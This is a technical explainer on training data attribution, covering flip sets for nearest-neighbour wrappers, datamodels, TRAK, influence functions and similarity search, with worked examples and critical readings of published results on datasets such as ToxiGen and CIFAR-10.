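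Refitting a nearest-neighbour wrapper after removing examples means recounting votes, which takes less than a second, while refitting the underlying network means fine-tuning it or training it from scratch. If refitting the wrapper flips a prediction, refitting the network may not.

### Flipping a nearest-neighbour vote

In the earlier example, the ten training examples nearest to a sentence had the labels T T B T T B T B B B, and with k = 5 the wrapper returned "toxic" by four votes to one. Deleting the nearest toxic example brings the benign example in sixth place into the vote, which becomes three to two. Deleting the next toxic example brings in the toxic example from seventh place, and the vote stays three to two. Deleting a third, originally in fourth place, brings in the benign example from eighth place, and the label changes to "benign".

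Deleting only two examples could not have flipped the label. A benign result needs three benign votes, and the third-nearest benign example is in eighth place, so it enters the nearest five only if at least three of the seven examples ahead of it are deleted. The examples in sixth and eighth place were not part of the original explanation, yet they determine when the label flips. If every example from sixth to two-hundredth place had been toxic, the explanation would have listed the same five examples, but the decision would have been far more stable.

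Suppose there are two labels and k = 5. Let a be the number of examples with the predicted label that are closer than the third-nearest example with the other label. The prediction flips only if at most two of these remain, so the smallest flip set has a − 2 members. Here a is 5, and any three of the five toxic examples ahead of eighth place form a smallest flip set, so there are ten. In a case that needs 211 deletions, the median for ToxiGen, a is 213 and there are 22,578 smallest flip sets. No example belongs to all of them, so a person disputing the decision can't claim that the outcome depended on any one example.

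Correcting labels is a much stronger change than deleting examples. A unanimous vote of five flips if three of the five labels change, no matter how many similar examples are next nearest. Someone who believes that the nearest examples are mislabelled should therefore recompute the vote with corrected labels, since deleting those examples may only replace them with others that have the same label.

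### Predicting a flip for logistic regression

Other classifiers have no simple count, and trying every subset is hopeless. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, search for flip sets of a logistic regression with two classes. Their faster method has four steps:

1. Estimate, with an influence function, how much deleting each training example would change the predicted probability.
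2. Sort the examples by how far they would move it towards the other label.
3. Add up the estimates from the top until the total would carry the probability across the threshold, usually 0.5.
4. Return the examples used so far, or nothing if the total never gets there.

Suppose a sentence has a toxic probability of 0.80 and the largest estimated drops are 0.12, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.04. Subtracting them in turn leaves 0.68, 0.58, 0.51 and 0.47, and the method returns four examples because the prediction flips only at the fourth. The slower method starts with this set, adjusts the weights as though the examples were gone, estimates the effects again and looks for a smaller set within the first. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which takes 2.3 passes on average. Neither method refits the classifier during the search, so any flip is an estimate that still has to be checked.

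Yang and colleagues checked the attributions by refitting the model without the examples. The table gives their 2023 results with BERT features. Percentages are of all test inputs, and set sizes are averages over the inputs for which the search returned a set.

| Dataset | Training examples | Set found | Flip confirmed, faster | Flip confirmed, slower | Size, faster | Size, slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
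| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 79% | 76% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
| Essays | 11,678 | 9% | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 83% | 78% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 53% | 49% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 90% | 73% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

The slower method returns smaller sets, but more of them fail to flip the prediction. Yang and colleagues write that removing a set almost always flips it. That holds for movie reviews but overstates the results for tweets, where about a quarter of the slower method's sets failed. On movie reviews, they also found that deleting examples ranked by estimated effect on the prediction changed the probabilities more than deleting the most similar ones.

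Some of the sets are tiny. The classifier wrongly labeled as negative a review that praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Deleting a single training example, a negative review of another film that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have reversed the label. The two reviews have little else in common, which gives the person disputing the label a decent case. Some high-confidence predictions also had small flip sets, so the size of a flip set provides information that the probability doesn't.

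The 9% for essays is harder to interpret. A classifier trained only on top-grade essays would give nearly every essay a top grade, so a flip set almost always exists. The low coverage must come mostly from the search failing to find one. One likely cause is how the search estimates changes in probability. It multiplies each example's effect on the logit by p(1 − p), the slope of the probability curve at the current prediction. At a probability of 0.99, the slope is 0.0099, so the estimated logit changes must total about 49 before the search predicts the required drop of 0.49. The actual distance from 0.99 to 0.5 is 4.6 logits. For confident predictions, the search can therefore run out of examples before it predicts a flip, even when refitting after far fewer removals would have produced one. Estimating the logit directly would avoid this error.

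### Searching by trial

Su and colleagues rank the candidate examples, select those whose label matches the prediction, and delete them in order, refitting the wrapper as they go, until its prediction changes. Then they look for a smaller set within the deleted examples. For nearest neighbours, the candidates are the whole training set, ranked by distance. For a decision tree, they are the examples in the input's leaf, and for L-means, the examples in its cluster. The nearest-neighbour search deletes one example at a time. The other two searches delete large blocks until the set is below 100, because refitting L-means on e-SNLI takes about 15 seconds and deleting examples one by one could take a month for a single input.

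They compared this search with the two methods of Yang and colleagues, using features from fine-tuned DeBERTa for all three. In their 2024 results, coverage is the share of test inputs for which a method proposed a set, and correctness is the share for which refitting confirmed the flip. The median size is calculated over confirmed sets only.

| Dataset | Classifier and search | Coverage | Correctness | Median size | Share of training set |
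|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Logistic regression, faster | 27.45% | 27.13% | 51 | 0.7% |
| | Logistic regression, slower | 27.45% | 26.49% | 33 | 0.5% |
| | Decision tree, greedy | 12.02% | 12.02% | 24 | 0.3% |
| | L-means, greedy | 100% | 100% | 6,377 | 91.4% |
| | Nearest neighbours, greedy | 100% | 100% | 211 | 3.0% |
| e-SNLI | Logistic regression, faster | 89.83% | 0.39% | 76,446.5 | 13.9% |
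| | Logistic regression, slower | 89.83% | 0.11% | 2 | 0.0004% |
| | Decision tree, greedy | 3.23% | 3.23% | 89 | 0.02% |
| | L-means, greedy | 100% | 100% | 140,523 | 25.6% |
| | Nearest neighbours, greedy | 100% | 100% | 77.5 | 0.01% |

Su and colleagues conclude that their approach has higher coverage and correctness than the earlier one. The numbers are higher for nearest neighbours and L-means, but they are weak evidence of better attribution. A search that refits after every deletion and stops when the label changes can only return sets whose removal changes the label, so its correctness equals its coverage by construction. Coverage is also guaranteed for nearest neighbours on ToxiGen, because once enough examples with the predicted label are gone, examples with a different label must win the vote. Deleting same-label examples in random order would also score 100% on both measures.

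Set size is more informative, though the medians come from different inputs. The tree's median of 24 covers only the 113 ToxiGen statements for which its search succeeded, presumably easy ones, while the nearest-neighbour median covers all 940. On e-SNLI, the slower method's median of 2 rests on about 11 sentence pairs. The classifiers also differ, so a small set may mean a good search or a model that changes its answers easily. A fair comparison would use one classifier, one set of inputs and several ways of ranking the candidates. The greedy search allows this because, as Su and colleagues point out, it accepts any ranking. A logistic regression on 6,980 short vectors also takes little compute to refit.

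The methods for logistic regression weren't designed for e-SNLI, which has three classes. They look for a probability crossing 0.5, which determines the label only when there are two classes. With three, a pair's probabilities could go from 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 without changing its label. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the formulation probably makes no sense with three classes, so the 0.39% shouldn't count as evidence for wrappers. On ToxiGen, which has two classes, the faster method was right for about 255 of the 258 sets it proposed. But it proposed few sets, and Su and colleagues suspect the cause was the three-to-one imbalance between benign and toxic statements. They also reran the methods on the original five datasets to check their setup, and found sets for 64% of movie reviews, where Yang and colleagues had reported 79%. They attribute such differences to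 random variation in how they split the data.

The tree's low coverage has a different cause. Its search is allowed to delete only examples from the input's own leaf. Once most of those are gone, the refitted tree can merge the rest with a neighbouring region with the same majority label, and the search has nothing left to delete.

The L-means figure of 6,377 for ToxiGen can't be right as described, because a set of same-label examples from one cluster can't be that large. The larger cluster has only 5,154 benign examples. Either the search used more of the training set than described, or the number is wrong. The correct figure would still be large, because L-means keeps its label until the clusters change.

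### An encoder that has already learned from the deleted examples

The most serious limit, which applies to every row of that table, is that the encoder stays fixed. Deleting the examples removes them from the wrapper model, but DeBERTa has already learned from them, as Su and colleagues acknowledge.

They describe the work of Yang and colleagues as having the same limitation, but Yang and colleagues used word counts and BERT features without fine-tuning. Their encoder had not been trained on the movie reviews, so refitting the logistic regression redid everything that had been learned from them. The film review would therefore have received a different label if that one training example had never been in the dataset. Removing the 211 examples doesn't support the same kind of conclusion, because nobody knows how a DeBERTa fine-tuned without them would have represented the sentence.

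The count from a fixed encoder could be higher or lower than the number of deletions needed with retraining. Fine-tuning draws examples with the same label together, including the deleted ones, which may partly explain why a typical ToxiGen statement has so many same-label neighbours. With fewer benign examples of that kind to draw it in, a retrained encoder might place the statement closer to the toxic ones, so that far fewer than 211 deletions would flip its prediction. Or the 5,000 or so benign examples that remain might teach the encoder the same features, and the statement would still have benign neighbours after all 211 were deleted.

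### Datamodels

Finding flip sets for a whole network takes either a great deal of retraining or a way of predicting its results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did the retraining first. They trained 300,000 copies of a small image classifier, ResNet-9, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. For each test photograph they recorded every copy's margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They then fitted a linear function that predicts the margin from the list of training examples present in the half S′:

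$$\text{margin}(x; S') \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

The weights θ are specific to one test photograph, and the function considers only which training images are present, not what they look like. For new random halves of the training set, its predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per half.

A flip set can be built from the images with the largest weights. If the predicted margin with the full training set is 3.0 and the four largest weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, deleting those four images should bring the margin to −0.1. Ilyas and colleagues used retraining to estimate how many images to delete. For each test photograph, they deleted the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, retrained several networks each time, estimated where the average margin would cross zero, and added 20% to the count for safety. When they retrained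 without the final set, networks got the photograph wrong on average for over 90% of 300 test photographs.

For half of the photographs, the estimated flip set had at most 200 or 250 images (the paper gives both figures), or at most 0.5% of the training set. For a fifth, it had fewer than 40. Ilyas and colleagues also tried changing the labels of training images instead of deleting them. For half of the test photographs, relabeling about 35 images was enough to flip the prediction, so for retrained networks too, changing an image's label has more effect than removing it. All of these flips turn a right answer into a wrong one. A person contesting a decision usually wants the reverse, which may take a different number of images.

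Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes the whole class of models that a training procedure produces from a dataset, not any one network. The network whose prediction someone disputes is one member of that class and may not be typical of it.

### The linear datamodeling score

Few people can train 300,000 networks, so researchers want attributions that need less compute but predict the results of retraining nearly as well. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common test for them, the linear datamodeling score. The evaluator draws random subsets of the training set, retrains the model on each, and records its actual outputs for a test input. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of the attribution scores of its examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test inputs.

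Suppose an attribution gives training examples A, B, C and D scores of 0.9, 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1, and the evaluator retrains on four pairs:

| Subset | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| B, D | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A, C | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| C, D | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The two middle subsets are in the wrong order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough in practice.

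The score uses ranks, so it doesn't measure whether an attribution gets the size of an effect right, and that size determines how many deletions flip a prediction. It also assumes that effects add up, which fails for duplicates. Deleting one of two copies may change nothing, while deleting both changes a lot. Random halves rarely reveal this problem for larger groups, since a random half has about a one in a thousand chance of omitting an entire group of ten near-duplicates, while a targeted deletion would omit all ten at once.

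In 2023, Park and colleagues tested methods that rank training examples by their closeness in a network's feature space, and these scored badly. They concluded that such methods couldn't meaningfully predict the outputs of retrained networks. Their own method, TRAK, did much better. It approximates the network with a kernel machine built from gradients and averages over several trained copies. These results are discouraging for wrappers, since a nearest-neighbour wrapper uses the same kind of ranking as the methods that scored badly.

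### Neighbours that flip a retrained network

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, reached a more favourable result with a targeted test. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs, they ranked the training images by similarity to the photograph, deleted the most similar ones, and retrained ResNet-9 from scratch. They looked for the fewest deletions that made the retrained model misclassify the photograph, on average across training runs, up to a limit of 1,280, about a quarter of the images in a class.

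| Attribution method | Networks trained for it | Flipped within 500 deletions | Flipped within 1,280 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 23% | 55% |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |

Datamodels built from all 300,000 networks still found smaller sets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, similarity needed fewer than 130 deletions for 16 of 30 test images and did better than TRAK with four networks.

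Three choices separate this method from a plain nearest-neighbour search, and each improved the results:

- **The features came from a network trained without labels.** Singla and colleagues used MoCo, a self-supervised method. Features from an ordinary classifier led to larger flip sets.
- **The candidates all shared the test image's class.** For a photograph of an aeroplane, the method ranks only aeroplanes.
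- **The distance was specific to the test image.** They trained a linear support vector machine with the test image on one side and every training image of its class on the other, then ranked the training images by their distance to its boundary. This gives more weight to whatever distinguishes the photograph from the rest of its class.

The advantage of self-supervised features fits the earlier account of collapse, since training without labels doesn't push all aeroplanes towards the same point. Wrapper boxes use the classifier's own features, which did worse in these tests. A separate encoder may be better at finding neighbours whose removal changes the network's prediction, but those neighbours would not be the ones that determined the wrapper's vote.

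The list of similar images is also the same whichever network is being explained. Singla and colleagues tested it on a different architecture, MobileNetV2, where it did better than the TRAK and mid-sized datamodel scores computed from ResNet-9. A ranking that contains no information about a network can't be faithful to how that network works. It can still identify images whose removal causes many networks to misclassify a photograph, which is what the deletion test measures.

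### Differences between training runs

All of the retraining tests so far average over several networks because two training runs on identical data give somewhat different models. Each run starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Suppose a toxicity classifier's margin for one sentence averages 0.5 across runs, with a standard deviation of 1. About 31% of runs would label the sentence benign even with no examples deleted. If an evaluator deletes ten examples, retrains once and sees the label change, it may well have changed by chance.

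With 25 runs before the deletion and 25 after, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.28, so a drop from 0.5 to −0.5 would be easy to detect. But a drop of 0.1, which is already large for a single training example, would need about 1,800 runs before and 1,800 after to reach three standard errors. This is why tests of deep networks tend to delete groups of examples. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the variation between runs, because deleting an example changes which examples share a batch from then on.

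Recent work has found the same instability in current systems and in the attributions themselves. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a behaviour into a model three times with identical settings, and the strength of the behaviour was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. The signals that identified the responsible training data also varied. Gradient direction beat chance on two of the runs, and gradient size beat chance on a different two. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK are inconsistent when only the order of the training data changes. A removal test can therefore fail because the attribution is wrong, or because the attribution or the retraining is noisy.

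*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates these sources of error for the linear datamodeling score and adds that evaluators may use too few subsets. It also notes that each retrained network supplies the outputs for every test input, so the errors for different inputs are correlated. Testing 10,000 inputs on a handful of retrained networks therefore provides much less evidence than 10,000 independent tests would. Averaging an attribution over several trained copies of the network, as TRAK does, reduces the noise that comes from the attribution itself.

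An average can also hide a change that matters. If a sentence's margin was 1 in every run before a deletion, and afterwards is 3 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half, the average is still 1 but the label now varies from run to run. Distributional attribution, which *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises, addresses this by measuring how data affects the whole distribution of outputs. *f-INE* takes a related approach and measures an example's influence by how easily one can tell training runs with it from runs without it.

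Su and colleagues describe their flip sets as deterministic, in contrast to datamodels, but this holds only once the encoder is fixed. They fine-tuned the encoder from a single random seed, and another seed would have produced different features and probably different neighbours.

### Retraining the encoder without a wrapper's flip set

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have retrained the encoder without a wrapper's flip sets and checked whether the predictions still flip. Singla and colleagues came closest, but their features came from a separate network that had been trained on all the images, and they didn't retrain it.

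Researchers working on image generators have run such removal tests on other attribution methods. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) retrained a generator from scratch without the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images, out of about 100,000, that each method identified. It calls this test the gold standard despite the compute required. *GUDA* (2026) trained ten generators, each without one CIFAR-10 class, and used them to evaluate less compute-intensive estimates of each class's contribution. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) compares images generated before and after attribution-based removal, with random removal as a reference.

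The 2024 study shows why the random control is necessary. Deleting 500 random images raised the generator's loss on the image in question by 0.0035, and deleting 4,000 raised it by the same amount. Since the increase didn't grow with the number of images deleted, it presumably comes mostly from retraining itself. Deleting the images a method selects has to raise the loss by more than this to be evidence that the method identified influential images.

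For ToxiGen, a builder could take 50 statements with their flip sets and fine-tune the pretrained DeBERTa without each set, using ten random seeds. Each run has to start from the pretrained model because the already fine-tuned one has learned from the examples being removed. Each statement also needs ten runs that delete the same number of random examples with the same label, and all the statements can share ten runs with no deletion. That makes 1,010 fine-tuning runs on fewer than 7,000 short sentences each. After every run, the builder would fit the nearest-neighbour wrapper to the new features and record the labels that the wrapper and DeBERTa's own output layer give the statement. The wrapper's labels would show whether removing a flip set still flips its prediction when the encoder is retrained. DeBERTa's labels would show whether the same examples affected the original model's prediction.

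## Choosing between wrappers, influence functions and similarity search

Few people can pay for a thousand fine-tuning runs to check the explanations of 50 predictions. Influence functions use a single trained network to estimate the outcome of retraining. Similarity search returns the training examples closest to the input, without estimating what retraining would do. Either can be better than a wrapper, depending on what someone wants to know.

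### What an influence function computes

The method comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. It gives one training example slightly more weight in the loss and calculates how the network's best weights would shift. With extra weight ε on example i, the best weights are

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \ell_j(\theta)$$

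At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example i's loss, and let H be the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss L curves in each direction. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition at ε = 0 gives the shift in the weights, and the chain rule gives the change in the logit z of a new input x:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+g_i=0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}g_i,\qquad \frac{dz(x)}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top H^{-1}g_i$$

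Deleting the example removes its 1/N share of the average, so ε is −1/N and the predicted change in the logit is $\frac1N\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top H^{-1}g_i$. Park and colleagues give the formula without the minus sign. Their version gives the effect of reducing an example's weight, although they describe it as the effect of raising the weight. The sign convention of an existing implementation is worth checking, because misreading it could swap the examples for and against a prediction.

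The gradient $g_i$ measures how much the training example's loss changes with each weight, and it is close to zero for an example that the network already fits well. The inverse curvature $H^{-1}$ converts this gradient into a change in the weights. The change is small in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights there would raise the loss on the other examples, and large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta z(x)$, measures how much the new input's logit depends on the weights that changed.

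Accounting for curvature can reverse the ranking of training examples. For example, a network might have two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the logit for a new input might depend equally on both. Training example A has a loss gradient of (3, 0.2) and example B has one of (0, 1). Adding the components ranks A first, with 3.2 against 1. Influence functions divide each component by its curvature before adding, which ranks B first, with 10 against 2.3. Implementations usually add a constant, called damping, to every curvature to avoid dividing by zero in a completely flat direction.

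| Calculation | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients only, no curvature | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Inverse curvature, damping 0.1 | 1.30 | 5.00 |
| Inverse curvature, damping 10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

B ranks first with little damping, because no other training example constrains the weight it affects, but A ranks first again when damping is heavy. Analysts choose the damping themselves, so two careful analysts can get different rankings from the same network.

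### Assumptions that deep networks break

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training reached a minimum, that there is only one minimum nearby, and that the change in the data is tiny. Linear models with a suitable penalty meet the first two conditions, but deep networks generally don't. Park and colleagues cite several papers that found influence functions unreliable for deep networks. In one of these, Basu and colleagues (2021) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

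*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* lists three things that influence functions leave out. The first is underspecification, where many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. If a network computes z = (a + b)x, the data can determine the sum a + b but not a or b separately. The loss stays flat when a rises and b falls by the same amount, so the Hessian H has no inverse.

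Influence functions also ignore the optimisation algorithm, which determines where in a flat region training stops. Suppose training takes T steps of size η along a direction with curvature h, and example i exerts a constant pull $g_i$. Giving the example extra weight ε throughout training shifts the final weight at a rate of

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon}=-g_i\,\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}$$

As training continues indefinitely, the shift approaches the influence function's estimate, $-g_i/h$. With 100 steps of size 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the two formulas agree almost exactly. With a curvature of 0.01, the influence function gives a shift of 100 per unit of pull, but the 100 steps produce only 9.5. Early stopping limits movement in flat directions much as damping does, so some damping can make the estimate more accurate as well as more stable.

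Finally, influence functions can leave out earlier stages of training. DeBERTa learned general English before it was fine-tuned on ToxiGen, but an influence function that uses the fine-tuning loss is calculated as if that loss alone had determined the final weights, regardless of where fine-tuning started. Someone whose post was removed therefore can't use it to find out whether the decision came from a ToxiGen statement or from the text DeBERTa learned from earlier.

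Unrolling avoids these assumptions by differentiating through the training steps, as the formula above does for one weight. For a real network, this requires following the whole training run, which is difficult at scale. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* presents SOURCE, a method that combines the two approaches by approximating unrolling with a formula similar to that of an influence function. This takes much less computation than following every step.

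### Why the estimates tend to be too small

Deleting an example is a larger change than the derivation of influence functions allows for, even in a model with one weight. Suppose a model gives every sentence the same toxicity score, fitted by squared error to four ratings, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best score is their average, 4. The influence function predicts that deleting the 10 will lower the score by 1.5, but the score actually falls by 2, to the average of the other three ratings.

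The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four examples, including the one being deleted. That example supplied a quarter of the curvature, so dividing the estimate by 1 − 0.25 corrects it exactly. The gap grows when several examples are deleted together. Deleting both 3 and 10 lowers the score by 2.5, but their influence estimates add up to only 1.25.

Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report this kind of underestimation when a model has about as many or more parameters than training examples. The toy model suggests why. In ordinary linear regression, each example's share of the curvature is, on average, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. With 1,000 weights and 100,000 examples, the average share is 0.01 and the correction hardly matters. With 5,000 examples it is 0.2, and the typical estimate is a fifth too small. Rubinstein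 and Hopkins propose a rescaled influence function.

### Attribution from the final network alone

Often nobody can repeat the original training. An auditor may have the final weights and the training set but no checkpoints, random seeds or budget. Damped influence functions still answer a precise question in this situation, though it isn't the question about retraining. Starting from the finished weights, look for the small change Δ that minimises

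$$-\frac1N\,g_i\cdot\Delta+\frac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

The first term rewards unlearning example i by raising its loss. The second penalises increases in the average loss, and the third penalises moving far from the current weights. If every damped curvature is positive, the solution is $\Delta=\frac1N(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$, which is the influence formula with damping λ. This version does not require the network to have reached a minimum. Bae and colleagues (2022) argued in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* that influence estimates for neural networks often match a local adjustment of this kind well even when they match retraining poorly.

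Slides from IBM Research turn the idea into an experiment that someone with only the final network can run:

1. Train the finished network a little further on the full training set.
2. Starting again from the finished network, train it equally far without the example in question.
3. Compare the two outputs for the test input.
4. Repeat with different random orderings of the data and average the differences.

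Further training changes the network even when no example is removed, so the effect of removing one should be measured against a network further trained on all the data. Suppose a sentence's toxic logit is 2.0 in the finished network, 2.3 after further training on all the data, and 2.1 after further training without the example. Removing the example lowered the logit by 0.2, the difference between 2.3 and 2.1. Comparing 2.1 with the original 2.0 would wrongly suggest that removing it raised the logit by 0.1.

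According to the slides, existing gradient methods all approximate this further training. These methods include gradient similarity, several versions of the influence function, and TRAK with a single network. Wei and colleagues, who proposed further training as the standard for comparison, found that methods that don't use curvature sometimes approximated it well, but less well as the training got longer. Influence functions were steadier but, surprisingly, less accurate.

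Further training takes much less compute than retraining, but it measures only the effect of leaving an example out of a few more passes. If the network memorised the example early on, the example's influence may persist through those passes. The measured effect is then small, although a network that had never seen the example might behave quite differently. Only retraining addresses a complaint that the developer should not have used a certain example in the first place.

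### Reducing the computation

The Hessian has one entry for each pair of weights. For ResNet-50, with about 25.6 million weights, it would fill roughly 2.6 petabytes at four bytes per entry. Practical methods never store the full matrix. They calculate the product of its inverse with one gradient, either by iteration or by assuming a simpler structure.

One iterative method uses the Neumann series. For a single curvature h between 0 and 2, the inverse is

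$$\frac1h = 1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\dots$$

With h = 0.5, the sums are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which quickly approach the correct value of 2. With h = 0.01, the correct value is 100, but the sum is still only about 63 after 100 terms. Flat directions, where the influence function allows the most movement, are therefore the slowest to calculate. Stopping early understates the movement along them, which has the effect of extra, unplanned damping.

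*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, speeds this up with an algorithm called ASTRA. ASTRA starts from EK-FAC, an existing approximation that replaces the Hessian with much smaller tables for each layer, and uses the series to correct that approximation. If the rough estimate of the curvature is 0.008 instead of 0.01, the corrected series gives 125, 93.8, 101.6 and 99.6. Four terms now come closer than 100 terms did before. Wang and colleagues report that ASTRA is easy to tune and needs fewer iterations than the plain series.

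Storing a gradient for every training example is the other main demand on computing resources. *GraSS* reduces the storage needed by using the fact that many entries in each gradient are zero or close to it. Neither improvement removes the assumptions behind the formula. A precise inverse makes the estimated effect of a small local adjustment more accurate, but the estimate can still differ from the effect of retraining.

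### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK around a model for which deletion estimates already work well, logistic regression. They treat the neural network as if it were one:

1. Approximate the network's logit by a straight-line function of the weights near their final values, so that each input's gradient serves as its feature vector.
2. Shorten these gradients by random projection.
3. Estimate the effect of deleting each training example, as one would for a logistic regression on those features.
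4. Average the scores over several independently trained networks.

The standard estimate for logistic regression includes the correction for an example's own share of the curvature. Let φ be the new input's feature vector, $\phi_i$ that of a toxic training example, $p_i$ the probability the model gives to that example's correct label, and K the curvature matrix of the total loss. Deleting the example lowers the toxic logit by about

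$$\tau_i=\frac{\phi^\top K^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i^\top K^{-1}\phi_i}$$

For a benign example, the sign is reversed. If $\phi^\top K^{-1}\phi_i$ is 0.8 and $\phi_i^\top K^{-1}\phi_i$ is 1, an example with $p_i$ = 0.6 scores 0.42 and one with $p_i$ = 0.99 scores 0.008. So two training sentences can be equally close to the input in this feature space even though their estimated effects differ by a factor of about 50.

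In 2023, Park and colleagues tested TRAK on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on BERT-base networks trained on QNLI, a text inference dataset. TRAK could match datamodels on the linear datamodeling score with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time. It was about as fast as the gradient methods of the time and predicted the outputs of retrained models much better. Influence functions and similarity search both scored poorly.

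Averaging attribution scores over several networks makes a large difference. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* describes gradient methods as efficient but prone to fail on networks whose loss has many minima, and uses ensembles to improve these methods. But averaged scores, like datamodels, describe the training procedure rather than the particular network that removed someone's post. According to Yolcu and colleagues, TRAK with a single network amounts to an influence function with a particular approximation of the curvature.

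### What similarity search leaves out

Similarity search needs an encoder and a distance measure. Yolcu and colleagues note that its output is class-unspecific, because the distance from a sentence to a training example is the same whether someone asks "why toxic?" or "why not benign?".

The inner product can also serve as the similarity measure, but it favours long vectors. For a test vector (1, 0), it gives a stored vector (10, 10) a score of 10 and (2, 0) a score of 2. Cosine similarity reverses the order, with scores of about 0.71 and 1. The inner product can therefore rank the same few long vectors at the top for many unrelated test vectors.

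The other methods become easier to compare if the encoder stays fixed and only a two-class output layer is refitted with a penalty λ on large weights. Let $r_i$ be the error on training example i, which is one minus its toxic probability for a toxic example and minus its toxic probability for a benign one. The scores for a new input with feature vector h are then as follows, up to constants:

| Method | Score of training example i |
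|---|---|
| Similarity search by inner product | $h_i\cdot h$ |
| Representer sum | $r_i\,(h_i\cdot h)$ |
| Influence function on the output layer | $r_i\,(h_i^\top H^{-1}h)$ |

Similarity search doesn't measure whether the layer learned anything from an example. The representer sum includes the example's error, and the influence function adds how strongly the other examples hold the weights in place. With a very strong penalty, the Hessian H is nearly the same in every direction, and the influence scores become proportional to the representer scores. A builder who uses similarity search can add the error term with almost no extra computation, since the output layer already provides it.

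Leaving out these terms is reasonable if the aim is to find precedents. A moderator who wants to know how human raters judged similar statements doesn't need an estimate of how much the network learned from those statements. Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) compared retrieval with gradient methods on text and found that the two select different training examples, although the retrieved examples had some of the same desirable properties.

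### Tests that reward resemblance

Hanawa and colleagues (2021) proposed two quick checks for example-based explanations. As Yolcu and colleagues describe them, the identical-class test counts how many of the top-ranked training examples belong to the class the network predicted. The identical-subclass test merges dissimilar classes, such as cats and lorries, into one class before training. The top-ranked examples for a cat should then be cats, even though the training labels did not distinguish cats from lorries.

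A method can pass the identical-class test by choosing examples of the predicted class at random. In the subclass test, choosing at random within the predicted class scores about 50% when the class has two equally common subclasses, so a high score requires some information about the input. That information doesn't have to come from the network being explained. A separate image encoder that distinguishes cats from lorries would score well even if the network used neither the cat's shape nor its fur.

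A failed test can also reveal something about the data. If the network misclassified a cat because the training set contained mislabelled cats, or because many lorry images had a watermark, a faithful explanation may well include examples that look out of place. Both tests count such examples as errors. The tests are useful for catching broken code or a poor distance measure, but they provide little evidence of whether the examples affected the prediction.

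### How a support vector machine compared with its rivals

Yolcu and colleagues (2025) used both checks to compare their own SVM surrogate, DualDA, with TRAK, TracIn, representer points, gradient similarity and several influence functions. They used all nine methods to explain 2,000 test images for each of three networks: a small one for MNIST digits, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 photographs and ResNet-50 for AwA2 animal photographs. On average, DualDA ranked fourth on MNIST, second on CIFAR-10 and first on AwA2.

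An average rank combines tests with little in common, so the individual AwA2 results are more useful:

| Test on AwA2 | DualDA | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Identical class | Perfect score | Most below 0.2; representer points, Arnoldi and TracIn did better |
| Identical subclass | Second | No method above 0.8 |
| Mislabelled examples | Excellent | Most did reasonably well; representer points did not |
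| Misleading cues | Perfect score | Representer points 0.2; the rest failed almost completely |
| Outputs after retraining on random subsets | Third | Two methods did better |
| Retraining on the top 10% only | First | All did worse |
| Retraining without the top 10% | Outside the top three | Differences were small |

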